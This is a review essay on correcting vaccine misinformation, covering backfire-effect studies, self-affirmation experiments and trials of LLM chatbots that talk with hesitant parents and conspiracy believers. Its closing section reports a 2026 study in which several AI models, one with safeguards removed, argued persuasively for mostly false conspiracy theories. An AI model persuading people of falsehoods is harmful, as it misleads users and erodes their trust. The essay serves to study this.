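Haglin (2017), in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*, repeated the flu experiment and did not find a backfire effect. Haglin describes Nyhan and Reifler's backfire effect as an increase in false beliefs, but their flu vaccine correction reduced the false belief and backfired only by lowering intentions to get vaccinated. Others have also failed to separate these two effects, which makes it easy to mistake a failure to find one for evidence against the other.

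Horne and colleagues adapted the materials from the MMR experiment for an online study with 315 American adults, 137 of them parents. Participants rated their attitudes towards vaccines one day and returned the next to view one of three sets of materials. One group read the autism correction. Another read a mother's account of her child's measles and three short warnings about the importance of vaccination, and saw pictures of sick children. The control group read about an unrelated scientific topic.

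The autism correction slightly reduced the belief that vaccines cause autism, but it changed people's general attitudes no more than the control text did. The material about disease improved attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations more than the control text did. This difference was largest, at 0.79, among the third of participants who started with the least favourable attitudes. Parents and non-parents responded alike.

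These results contradict the idea that frightening stories and pictures generally make people more suspicious of vaccines. They are less informative about whether corrections lower people's intention to vaccinate, because Horne and colleagues combined five questions into one attitude score, including one about whether the risks of vaccines outweigh the benefits and one about whether the participant planned to vaccinate. If the correction made people less afraid of vaccines but also less willing to use them, the two changes could have cancelled out. The least favourable third also included only about 33 people per condition, and everyone answered immediately after reading.

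Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, thought that a correction might do more harm after a delay. They recruited 120 students in Edinburgh and Naples and randomly assigned them to four groups of 30. One group read a booklet that set ten vaccine myths beside the facts. Another saw diagrams comparing the risks of the diseases with the risks of the vaccine, a third saw pictures of sick children, and a control group read general advice about safe healthcare. All four groups answered the same questions immediately afterwards and again a week later.

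Immediately after reading the myths and facts, students believed in the autism link slightly less than the control group did. A week later they believed in it more, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to vaccinate than the control group, by almost a point out of six. The pictures had a larger effect on beliefs about side effects, which were more than two points worse than the control group's after a week. The diagrams did the least harm but did not help.

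Pluviano and colleagues attribute the booklet's results to familiarity. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. A student who reads that the link between vaccines and autism is a myth may remember a week later reading something about vaccines and autism, but forget that it was a myth. Nina's case is different because she remembers the correction and believes it.

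Pluviano and colleagues found higher false beliefs again in 2019, when they gave the booklet to parents, but that study had only 60 participants. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson then repeated the 2017 experiment in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), with 380 adults in the United Kingdom, about 76 per condition. They used seven questions for each outcome instead of one, and added a condition in which people read the ten myths, each labelled as a myth, without any facts. If familiarity causes backfire effects, this condition should have produced the largest one.

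No condition backfired for either beliefs or intentions, immediately or after a week. The myths and facts reduced belief in the autism link and worries about side effects immediately after people read them. The improvement was weaker a week later and no longer significant once Ecker and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. People's willingness to vaccinate did not change in any condition. The pictures of sick children had no significant effect on any measure.

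Ecker and colleagues also looked separately at parents of young children and at the third of participants most sceptical of vaccines, and found no backfire effect in either group. But the sceptical third had only about 25 people per condition. A study would need nearly 60 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 45% in the share of people very likely to vaccinate. Using seven questions helps somewhat by making the measure more precise. Still, the study is better evidence against Pluviano and colleagues' large effects in ordinary samples than against Nyhan and colleagues' effect in sceptical parents.

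### Unreliable questions

Some people give more negative answers about vaccines after a correction for reasons unrelated to it. In Ecker and colleagues' control group, 20% of participants expressed more negative views of vaccines immediately after reading general healthcare advice than they had a few minutes earlier, compared with 5% of participants who read the myths and facts. If the researchers had looked only at people who read a correction, they might have mistaken ordinary inconsistency for a backfire effect.

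Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, studied this problem in two experiments with 388 and 532 participants. They asked participants how strongly they believed 21 false claims, such as that the British spread Marmite consists mainly of meat. Only some participants then read corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

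Swire-Thompson and colleagues counted an answer as a backfire if belief rose by at least two points on a 0-to-10 scale. In the first experiment, an average of 13% of answers met this criterion after a correction and 24% did without one. Backfires were most common for claims that the uncorrected group rated least consistently. The correlation between this consistency and a claim's backfire rate was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Claims that people thought important or had believed strongly did not backfire more often, although researchers had often expected them to.

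In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that 81% of reported backfire effects came from single-question measures, although these were only half of the measures they examined. A single question is usually less reliable than several combined, because one careless answer affects the result more. Nyhan and colleagues used a single question for each outcome in both vaccine experiments.

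Unreliable questions do not fully explain the MMR result. Nyhan and colleagues compared parents who read the correction with parents who did not, and careless answers should have been about equally common in both groups. Random errors make such a comparison less precise but do not bias it in one direction. These errors could still have contributed to the published findings if many researchers tested many messages on small groups and published mainly the striking results. That seems a plausible explanation for the flu finding, which was barely statistically significant, but a less plausible one for the fall in intention in the MMR experiment. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured only beliefs, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether corrections affect intentions.

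Nyhan's *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021) criticises later research and media coverage for exaggerating how general the backfire effect in belief was, and concludes that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. The belief results of both vaccine experiments fit this conclusion.

### Hesitant parents in Vermont

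No one seems to have exactly repeated the MMR experiment with hesitant parents. The closest work is a pair of trials in Vermont that Clayton, Flynn and colleagues, including Nyhan, reported in *Evaluating the Effects of Vaccine Messaging on Immunization Intentions and Behavior* (2021). They worked with the state health department, which allowed them to check children's vaccination records.

In one trial, researchers surveyed parents of children aged ten or under and invited the more hesitant two thirds to a second survey. Some of these parents read nothing, some read the health department's standard letter, and others read a version of the letter with an added passage that either said most Vermont parents vaccinate or refuted common myths about vaccines. The main analysis covered 678 parents whose children the researchers could find in the state's records.

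The myths letter had no significant effect on parents' beliefs about vaccines or their intention to vaccinate a future child. On a scale from 1 to 4, parents who read it scored 0.065 higher on intention than parents who read nothing, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.16. If a quarter of parents had lowered their answer by one point and the rest had not changed theirs, the average would have fallen by 0.25, well outside this interval. Six months later, the children of parents who read the letter were about as likely to be up to date with their vaccines as other children in the trial.

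This is good evidence that the letter did not put off mildly hesitant parents on average. But most of the parents were only mildly hesitant. The cut-off for the second survey was a score of 6.7 out of 100 on a hesitancy scale, and only 14% of the parents in the main analysis had ever declined a vaccine for their child. The letter may still have put off some of that 14% without affecting the average much. The letter also covered vaccine myths in general, whereas the CDC text in the MMR experiment was only about autism.

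In the other trial, Clayton and colleagues sent letters to 808 households with a child of about 8 or 20 months who was overdue for at least one vaccine, according to the state's records. The parents were not necessarily behind because they had doubts about vaccines. Every household got a letter, so the researchers could only compare the myths version with the standard one. They planned to follow the children for six months, but the Covid-19 pandemic cut this to between one and four months.

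Among the 618 children with follow-up data, those whose parents got the myths letter were 5.5 percentage points less likely to be fully up to date, but the share of recommended doses they had received was 4.5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, so they give little reason to think the myths letter helped or harmed.

A proper repeat of the MMR experiment would probably need to be larger than the original. The smallest fall within Nyhan and colleagues' interval was from 70% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a researcher would need about 350 hesitant parents per message, two and a half times as many as in the original. Asking the parents what they were thinking when they answered would also help. If the correction reminds people like Nina of other objections, a doctor could address those objections in conversation,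 which a fixed text cannot do.

### The CDC's change of wording

Anyone who repeats the experiment will also have to account for a change in what the CDC says about vaccines and autism. For years, the agency said on its website that research had found no link between them. According to HealthDay (2025), the CDC changed the page on 19 November 2025 to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do.

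The page kept its heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but with an asterisk. Newser's *CDC Adds Asterisk to Page on Autism, Vaccines* (2025) connects this with the confirmation hearings of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Senator Bill Cassidy had said that Kennedy assured him the CDC would not remove such statements from its website. Nyhan and colleagues had used a different page, on the safety of the MMR vaccine, for their correction.

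The new wording did not follow from new evidence of a link. The American Academy of Pediatrics responded that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, carried out in seven countries and involving over 5.6 million people, had found no link. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes the academy's president, Susan Kressly, as calling this conclusion "clear and unambiguous".

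The CDC's argument also requires proof that no amount of research could provide. Horne and colleagues pointed out ten years earlier that it is difficult, even in principle, to give compelling evidence that a risk does not exist. Studies of millions of children can show that any effect of vaccines on autism would have to be very small, but they cannot show that it is exactly zero. By the same reasoning, the CDC could not deny that vaccines cause unrelated traits such as left-handedness.

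The CDC's change of position makes later experiments harder to compare with the original. Nyhan and colleagues did not tell parents that their correction came from the CDC, and a researcher could leave out the source again. But parents may now have heard that the agency no longer stands by the claim, which will make some of them less inclined to believe the correction. Their doubt need not be defensive, because a parent who trusts the CDC and knows little about the studies now has reason to think the question is open, even though the evidence shows it is not.

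## Ways of reducing defensiveness

A parent who already accepts that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism probably won't become more willing to vaccinate after reading another fact sheet about autism. If people resist health information because it threatens them, making it less threatening may help. Psychologists have mostly tried to do this with self-affirmation, an exercise in which people reflect on a value important to them, such as friendship or religion. The exercise is usually unrelated to health, and the health message stays the same.

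### Self-affirmation theory

The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people want to see themselves as good, sensible and capable. An article about the dangers of caffeine suggests to a woman who drinks five cups of coffee a day that she has been careless with her health. She can protect her view of herself by deciding that the article is wrong. But according to Steele, she mainly needs to feel that she is a sensible person overall. If she has just been thinking about how good a friend she is, she can admit that she drinks too much coffee and still think well of herself.

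If the theory is right, affirmation should mainly affect people whom the message threatens. It should also make them more objective, but not necessarily more likely to agree with the message. People who have affirmed themselves should notice a bad argument at least as easily as anyone else.

### The first experiments

Sherman and colleagues tested the theory on 60 women at Stanford University, 28 of whom drank coffee. The women ranked five kinds of value by importance and read Liberman and Chaiken's high-threat article about caffeine. Half then filled in a questionnaire about the value they had ranked first, and the other half about the value they had ranked last. The table shows the women's average acceptance of the article on a 9-point scale.

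| | Coffee drinkers | Non-drinkers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Affirmed | 7.23 | 5.81 |
| Not affirmed | 4.15 | 6.22 |

Affirmed coffee drinkers also said they would cut down on caffeine more than unaffirmed ones (6.10 compared with 2.73). These differences are very large, but each average for coffee drinkers comes from only about 14 women.

It is also unclear what the exercise changed. The women did it after reading the article, so it can't have affected how closely they read. Affirmed and unaffirmed coffee drinkers recalled having about the same mix of favourable and critical thoughts while reading. Affirmed women who reported more favourable thoughts accepted the article more (a correlation of 0.46), but among unaffirmed women the two were barely related (0.09). Sherman and colleagues saw this as a sign that affirmation had made the women less defensive. But with about 30 women in each group,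 the difference between the correlations could well be due to chance.

In their second experiment, 61 sexually active students wrote for five minutes about either their most important value or one they had ranked ninth. They then watched a film in which six young people described living with AIDS. Students who had written about their most important value (the affirmed group) rated their own risk of HIV higher than the others did (4.0 compared with 2.8 on a 9-point scale). The experimenter then paid everyone an extra $3 and offered them condoms at ten cents each. Half of the affirmed students bought some, compared with a quarter of the others. The purchases are better evidence than the ratings because the students spent their own money and the film's advice was sound. However, the difference in purchases would not have been statistically significant if one more unaffirmed student had bought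 condoms.

In an earlier experiment with more mixed results, Reed and Aspinwall (1998, *Self-Affirmation Reduces Biased Processing of Health-Risk Information*) asked some of 66 female students to recall their own acts of kindness. All the students then saw evidence for and against a link between caffeine and fibrocystic disease. Heavy caffeine consumers who had recalled their kindness turned to the evidence for the link sooner and found it more convincing than the evidence against it. But they also had weaker intentions to cut down than heavy consumers who had not done the exercise, although a week later there was no sign that they had cut down less. By then they also remembered less of the evidence against the link. Reed and Aspinwall counted this as less biased processing, but forgetting the evidence on one side does not clearly make someone more objective.

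Affirmation may also make a threat harder to ignore. *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009) describes an experiment in which 84 people read about the health risks of caffeine and then did a word-recognition task. The results suggested that threatening ideas were more active in the minds of coffee drinkers who had affirmed themselves. This finding alone doesn't show that they were more open to the message, because Blumberg and his colleagues had interpreted a similar result after an HIV film as suppression. But the affirmed coffee drinkers also rated the message more highly and were more inclined to take precautions, so openness is the more likely explanation.

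Sometimes self-affirmation changes people's view of their own risk without making the evidence more convincing. In *Self-affirmation and the biased processing of threatening health-risk information*, Harris and Napper (2005) gave young women a leaflet linking alcohol to breast cancer. Among women at higher risk, those who had affirmed themselves felt more fear while reading, rated their risk as higher and were more inclined to cut down on alcohol. They did not believe more strongly in the link or rate the evidence as stronger. Perhaps affirming themselves made it easier to accept that the information applied to them.

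### Smaller effects in the combined evidence

Two meta-analyses published in 2015 combined the experiments done so far. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* covered 144 tests, and *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* covered 16 studies. The table compares their average effects with Sherman and colleagues' results for coffee drinkers and condom buyers, converted to the same scale (d).

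| | Acceptance | Intention | Behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sherman and colleagues | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* | – | 0.26 | 0.27 |

An effect of 0.17 means the average affirmed person accepts a message more than about 57% of unaffirmed people do. The average effects are reliably above zero, but they are much smaller than the effect in the early caffeine experiment, which is therefore a poor guide to affirmation's usual effect.

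The larger effect on behaviour in the second row is odd if affirmation works by persuading people. They would first accept the message, then intend to change and finally act, and the effect would normally shrink at each step. *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* also found that studies with larger effects on intentions did not have larger effects on behaviour. Affirmation might change behaviour mostly by other means, such as giving people more self-control.

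But the figure for behaviour may also be too high. These tests averaged only 59 participants, and an experiment that small would detect an effect of 0.32 only about one time in five. If researchers published mainly positive results, the average published effect would be larger than the true one.

*The impact of self-affirmation on defensive processing of health messages* (He, 2016) combined 55 studies with a total of 10,611 participants and again found small benefits. But affirmation worked best when the message had little personal relevance to participants, and the most common exercises didn't work when it was highly relevant. This is roughly the opposite of what the theory predicts and what Sherman and colleagues found. The studies with more threatened participants may have differed in other ways, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use affirmation on people at risk.

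### Larger tests outside the laboratory

*Adapting a self-affirmation intervention for use in a mobile application for smokers* (Taber, McQueen and colleagues, 2019) describes a publicly registered 2018 trial of a self-affirmation exercise that people could do on a phone. The trial recruited 603 American smokers. Some answered questions about their own kindness, such as whether they had ever been considerate of another person's feelings, before reading a message about the harms of smoking. The exercise didn't make them accept the message more, and it reduced both their intention to quit and their estimates of their own risk.

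The smokers spent little time on the message, and many of those who had to write examples of their kindness gave little detail. This might explain why the exercise didn't help, but not why it did harm. People using a health app may be just as hurried, so the exercise would probably need to work under those conditions to be of much use.

Haire, Lépine and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-affirmation Encourage HIV-Prevention?*, avoided the problem of hurried participants by having interviewers meet 563 female sex workers in Senegal in person. The interviewers asked half the women to talk about an experience that had made them proud. The researchers measured the women's estimates of their HIV risk, whether they took free condoms, and whether they signed up for an HIV test and took it. They found no evidence that this affirmation improved HIV prevention. With this many participants, they would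 probably have detected an effect as large as the 0.32 in the earlier studies.

Haire and colleagues had anticipated that affirmation might not work as well in Senegal. Most earlier experiments took place in the United States and Britain, where talking about one's achievements may feel more natural, and most participants were students whose habits carried little stigma. Feeling proud for a few minutes may do little for a woman who fears that carrying condoms will reveal that she does sex work.

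Affirmation also failed in a situation much like Nina's. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* (Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues, 2017) combined the exercise with a correction of the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Among parents with negative attitudes towards vaccines, affirmation did not raise intentions to vaccinate after the correction, and the researchers thought it might even lower them. If parents like Nina became less willing to vaccinate because they were defending their views, affirmation should have helped, so either the exercise was too weak or that explanation is wrong.

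The average effect of self-affirmation can also be close to zero because people react in opposite ways. According to *Understanding self-affirmation effects*, affirmation made people with high self-esteem more accepting of a health message and people with low self-esteem less accepting. Reflecting on an important value may remind some people that they have not lived up to it.

### Weak and unreasonable messages

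Most experiments on affirmation used messages that the researchers thought people should accept, so a reader who became more objective would look the same as one who became more compliant. To distinguish the two, researchers have to use messages that deserve less agreement.

In *Feelings of vulnerability in response to threatening messages*, Ferrer, Harris and colleagues (2011) gave female caffeine consumers either a strong or a weak message about caffeine and breast disease. Affirmation made the women feel more vulnerable and more inclined to cut down only if they read the strong message. In *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents*, Good, Harris and colleagues (2015) add that affirmed women who read the weak message felt less at risk than unaffirmed women did. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Xiaoquan Zhao and Xiaoli Nan, in which affirmation made people more critical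 of a weak message about the benefits of quitting smoking.

Good and colleagues told 125 British teenagers aged 16 to 18 that they needed at least an hour of physical activity every day, and that getting less would raise their risk of heart disease. Only two of the teenagers were that active. Self-affirmation made the least active more receptive to the message, but it made the moderately active less receptive. This seems sensible, because the case for exercise is strong but the evidence for a threshold of exactly an hour a day is debatable, and a teenager who exercises for an hour four days a week has less reason to worry than one who never does.

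Affirmation may not always have this effect. Some psychologists think that it makes people more confident, and that confident people think less carefully. In that case, affirmation should make weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. Some experiments on attitude change have found this pattern. The health studies have mostly found the opposite, but they are few and fairly small.

A false claim that looks well supported is a harder test, because readers may not be able to find anything wrong with it. Sherman and colleagues used an article of this kind, whose claim about caffeine was probably wrong. Affirmed coffee drinkers believed it more than any other group, including the non-drinkers, who had read the same evidence with nothing at stake. If affirmation had only removed their bias, they should have believed it about as much as the non-drinkers did. The study included so few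 women that the difference may be partly chance, but it doesn't support the idea that affirmation protects people from a convincing falsehood.

### Writing about the problem

In *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing*, Lauren Block and Patti Williams tested a method that works directly on the message. They suspected that threatened readers stop thinking about a message once they reach the alarming part. If so, getting them to think about that part again might help them process the rest.

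In the first experiment, 123 students read a bulletin about the health problems that caffeine might cause and how to cut down. Half then wrote a short essay about the problems, and the other half wrote about the solutions. Among students who drank at least two cups of coffee or tea a day, the message was more persuasive to those who had written about the problems (4.9 on a 7-point scale) than to those who had written about the solutions (3.7). Lighter drinkers showed no reliable difference.

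Heavier drinkers who wrote about the problems also remembered more of them, but this could be because they had just written them down. More surprisingly, they also remembered more of the recommendations, an average of 3.2 compared with 1.8 among those who wrote about the solutions. This fits the idea that the essay made them think more about the whole bulletin.

A second experiment, with 92 students, tested whether the design of a leaflet about olestra could have the same effect. Some versions included a drawing and instructions that encouraged readers to think about the possible harms. These versions were more persuasive to students who ate a lot of low-fat snacks (5.4 compared with 4.7), and those students recalled more of the threatening information. However, they were no better overall at identifying which statements the leaflet had contained. They were better at rejecting false statements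 but slightly worse at recognising true ones, so they may just have become more likely to answer "no".

In both versions of the method, people are asked to think about the harm, but not about whether it is real. The olestra leaflet included the view of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that olestra was safe, and in 2003 the FDA stopped requiring a warning label on snacks that contained it. Yet among people who had thought about the harms, heavier snackers agreed with the warning more than lighter snackers did (5.4 compared with 4.3). Neither experiment included a weak message, so they can't show whether the extra thinking improved people's judgement or just made the harm more vivid.

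### Good moods and greater confidence

A good mood may also make bad news easier to face. In 2002 Rajagopal Raghunathan and Yaacov Trope found that coffee drinkers in a good mood remembered more of the harmful effects of caffeine and were more inclined to cut down. Enny Das and Bob Fennis reported in 2008 that people at risk examined a health message carefully and without bias only if the researchers had first put them in a good mood. A good mood made people who were not at risk less careful.

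It is unclear whether affirmation works simply by cheering people up. In Sherman and colleagues' caffeine experiment, the affirmed women felt better about themselves than the others but were in no better a mood, which suggests that mood doesn't explain the effect. But Harris and Miles, in *Comparing the effects of self-affirmation and positive affect*, found that people used more positive emotional language when they wrote about their values than when they did a control task. A single question about mood may not be sensitive enough to detect the difference.

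Advice that makes people more confident of protecting themselves may change their behaviour more than affirmation does. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2015) combined experiments that had raised self-efficacy, and found effects of 0.50 on intentions and 0.46 on behaviour. These are larger than the average effects of affirmation, but the comparison is unfair because it includes only experiments that succeeded in making people more confident. The figures also provide little evidence about how well people judge health information. If Ruth, the smoker who couldn't quit, learned a technique that got her past the first weekend, she would have less reason to deny that smoking causes cancer, but she would know no more about the evidence.

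### Encouraging people to look

*Do Negative Self-Evaluative Emotions Enhance Healthier Food Choices?* lists reduced avoidance of health information as an effect of self-affirmation. In 2012, Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd tested this in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants filled in an online risk calculator and then chose whether to see their result. Those who had affirmed themselves were less likely to decline. Affirmation also removed the extra reluctance that people otherwise showed when the disease was untreatable or when a bad result might require them to do something unpleasant.

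Whether this is an improvement depends on the person. Clara had a good reason not to learn whether she would develop Huntington's disease, and an exercise that made her feel secure enough to take the test might leave her worse off once the feeling passed. Howell and Shepperd later found that asking people to think about their reasons for and against learning their risk could also reduce avoidance. This method seems better suited to a decision like Clara's, because it makes her consider what she would do with the result, even if she still declines the test.

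Affirmation may also help people decide which tests are worth taking. According to Good and colleagues, Guido van Koningsbruggen and Enny Das found in 2009 that affirmation led people to give more weight to their own risk when deciding whether to take an online diabetes test. This is a better sign of good judgement than a general rise in testing would be, because the test is most useful to people who are likely to have diabetes.

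## AI chatbots in conversation with vaccine-hesitant people

Self-affirmation tries to make the reader more receptive to a fixed health message, whereas a conversation can adapt the message to the reader. The correction about autism that Nina, the uneasy parent, read did not mention her other worries, about drug companies and about her baby getting several injections at once. A chatbot could have answered these worries one at a time if she had typed them in. The newest chatbots use large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can reply to almost anything a person types.

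Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot tailors its reply to a vaccine-hesitant person's own objection, such as one about drug companies, and the person can then raise another. A personal letter could also be tailored to the objection, but the person couldn't argue with it.

### The experiments on conspiracy theories

The method comes from two experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI model summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the belief with a model that argued against it, and rated their confidence again. A control group discussed an unrelated topic. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the theories ranged from faked moon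 landings to claims about vaccines.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that these conversations had unusually large effects for a correction (d of 0.79 and 1.15), which were still present two months later. The researchers ran two more experiments to find out why. In one, 1,290 American believers talked to GPT-4. An ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, and one in which the model was told to inform rather than persuade lowered it by 11.6. Halving the length of the replies, calling the exchange a debate, or warning people that the AI would try to change their minds also made no detectable difference. But when the model had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

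This suggests that facts matter more than manner. However, the model replaced the facts with analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11, which may have put some of them off. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so manner may still contribute something.

In the other experiment, 903 people talked to the newer GPT-5.2 or received a single tailored message from it. The conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and the message by 11.8, compared with 1.4 in the control group. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a conversation. No group read a general leaflet, so the results don't show how much the tailoring adds.

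Costello and colleagues think their results are hard to reconcile with the view that motivated reasoning makes conspiracy believers insensitive to evidence. The results fit better with Kunda's account, in which people give up a conclusion they like when they can no longer justify it. A model that can answer each of a believer's reasons makes the belief harder to justify. It may also be easier to give up a theory about the moon landing than to accept that one's own habit causes cancer.

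### Chatbots compared with leaflets

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as they knew, not yet vaccinated. HPV (human papillomavirus) is sexually transmitted and can cause cervical and other cancers. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

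Some parents read their own government's material about the vaccine, some received no message, and others talked to GPT-4o, which replied either at its usual length or in at most three sentences. The researchers gave both versions of the chatbot each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Parents had to spend at least three minutes talking or reading. The table shows how much higher intentions to vaccinate were among these parents than among those who received no message, in points out of 100.

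| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual replies | 12.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The chatbots worked, but no better than the government material, and the one with short replies did worse at first. After 45 days, only the material still had a statistically significant effect, but the differences between it and the chatbots were by then small enough to be due to chance, so this doesn't show that its effect lasted longer.

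All three methods made parents' reasons for not vaccinating seem less important to them on average, but none changed their general hesitancy about vaccines or detectably increased vaccination. Only 82 parents reported that their child had been vaccinated by day 45, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. For the chatbot with usual replies, the odds ratio for vaccination was 1.72, with an interval from 0.89 to 3.31.

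Tailoring may have helped less here than with conspiracy theories because the parents' objections were common ones. Their most important objection was side effects, followed by the view that vaccination is a family decision and the fact that the child was not sexually active. A leaflet can address common worries about side effects, but leaflets rarely exist for specific conspiracy theories, such as one about a particular assassination.

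A larger trial had a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that 7,368 Americans, some of whom did not yet have children, talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a CDC brochure, or talked to the model about something else. Talking about the vaccine raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, compared with 8.0 and 5.5 for the brochure, but these differences were not statistically significant. In an earlier American trial that Sehgal and colleagues describe, a GPT-4 chatbot did better than a CDC brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot.

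Trials that don't compare chatbots with a leaflet can make chatbots look more useful than they are. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, senior author on the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that comparing a chatbot with nothing "isn't really a fair test".

This problem affects the trial closest to Nina's case. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* describes an experiment with 180 American parents who had doubts about the MMR vaccine. Half read four panels of information about the vaccine and then had a motivational interview with an AI, a conversation that draws out people's own reasons for change instead of arguing with them. The other half read and talked about car seats. Afterward, the vaccine group was about one point more willing to use the vaccine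 on a 7-point scale (interval 0.72 to 1.34). The effect was about the same size in a separate follow-up sample of 66 parents.

This is encouraging, given how hesitant parents reacted to the CDC's text about autism. But the panels alone might have produced the effect. The trial also accepted anyone who scored 6 or lower on the 7-point scale, which includes parents who were already fairly willing.

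### Booking a vaccine without becoming more willing

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, did find an effect on behaviour. They followed 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China. For two weeks, parents in half of the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot that looked up its answers in a database that public health experts had checked. The other parents received only the usual local vaccine promotion.

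After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were bookings, which parents reported themselves. Official records showed that 17 girls in the chatbot group had been vaccinated, and one in the other group. Two weeks was a short time to get an appointment, because families had to pay for the vaccine and the most popular version was in short supply.

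Parents in the chatbot group also learned more. Their average score on ten statements about HPV and the vaccine, some of them false rumours, rose from 6.3 to 7.1, while the other group's hardly changed. But the chatbot had no detectable effect on parents' confidence in the vaccine or their willingness to vaccinate, which fell slightly in both groups.

This result is almost the reverse of the MMR experiment, in which the correction changed a belief and lowered intentions. Over 70% of the Chinese parents were willing to vaccinate before the trial began, so the chatbot may mainly have helped willing parents to act. Many of them asked about safety and whether their daughter was the right age. Almost half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the other parents. The researchers also sent the chatbot group a link every four days, and these reminders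 alone may have prompted some of the bookings. The trial ended after two weeks, so it can't show whether the gap lasted.

A chatbot that is part of a health service may have an advantage over a three-minute conversation in a survey. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Berdugo and Pan, 2025) summarises a Hong Kong trial in which a chatbot increased vaccination more than the standard approach did. Sehgal and colleagues point out that this chatbot was not a large language model and worked within an organised health service. They also report that the chatbot in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) made people more willing to do a stool test but not to have a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange.

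The models in these HPV trials are now well behind the best available. A newer model might produce better arguments, but GPT-4 Turbo was already fairly reliable. In the trial with 7,368 people, a second AI model rated only 0.4% of its claims as medically inaccurate. Better arguments also won't help people who can't afford the vaccine.

### Whether the most hesitant people moved

These trials mostly report average changes, which can hide a minority who became less willing. Sehgal and colleagues compared parents by 13 characteristics, including politics, religion and trust in AI, and found no reliable differences in how they responded. They did not compare parents by initial hesitancy. The closest measure they used was whether parents or their children had been vaccinated against Covid-19, which made no detectable difference.

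In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups began the second survey but dropped out before giving their intentions, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Parents with missing answers had been slightly more hesitant on average. Some may have left to avoid the information, though others may have had technical problems or little time.

In the trial with 7,368 people, the conversation was more likely than the brochure to raise a person's vaccination intention by over 30 points, though the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data. A few people may benefit a great deal from a conversation even if conversations work no better than brochures on average. These people need not be the most hesitant, since someone who starts at 60 can also rise by more than 30 points.

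The conspiracy experiments provide the best evidence that firm believers can change their minds. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell even among the fifth of participants who were most certain at the start. In the first experiment, belief fell by 8.0 points among those who called the theory very or extremely important to them. However, these people had volunteered for online studies and stayed to hear opposing arguments.

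### When the AI argues for something false

A chatbot that can persuade parents to vaccinate may be just as persuasive when it gives bad advice. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. The table shows how much their belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

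| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an AI fact-checker, yet most of the models could raise belief in them about as well as lower it. In the experiments with GPT-4o that did not require accuracy, people even rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them. Some results suggested that truth helped. With the first model in the table, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

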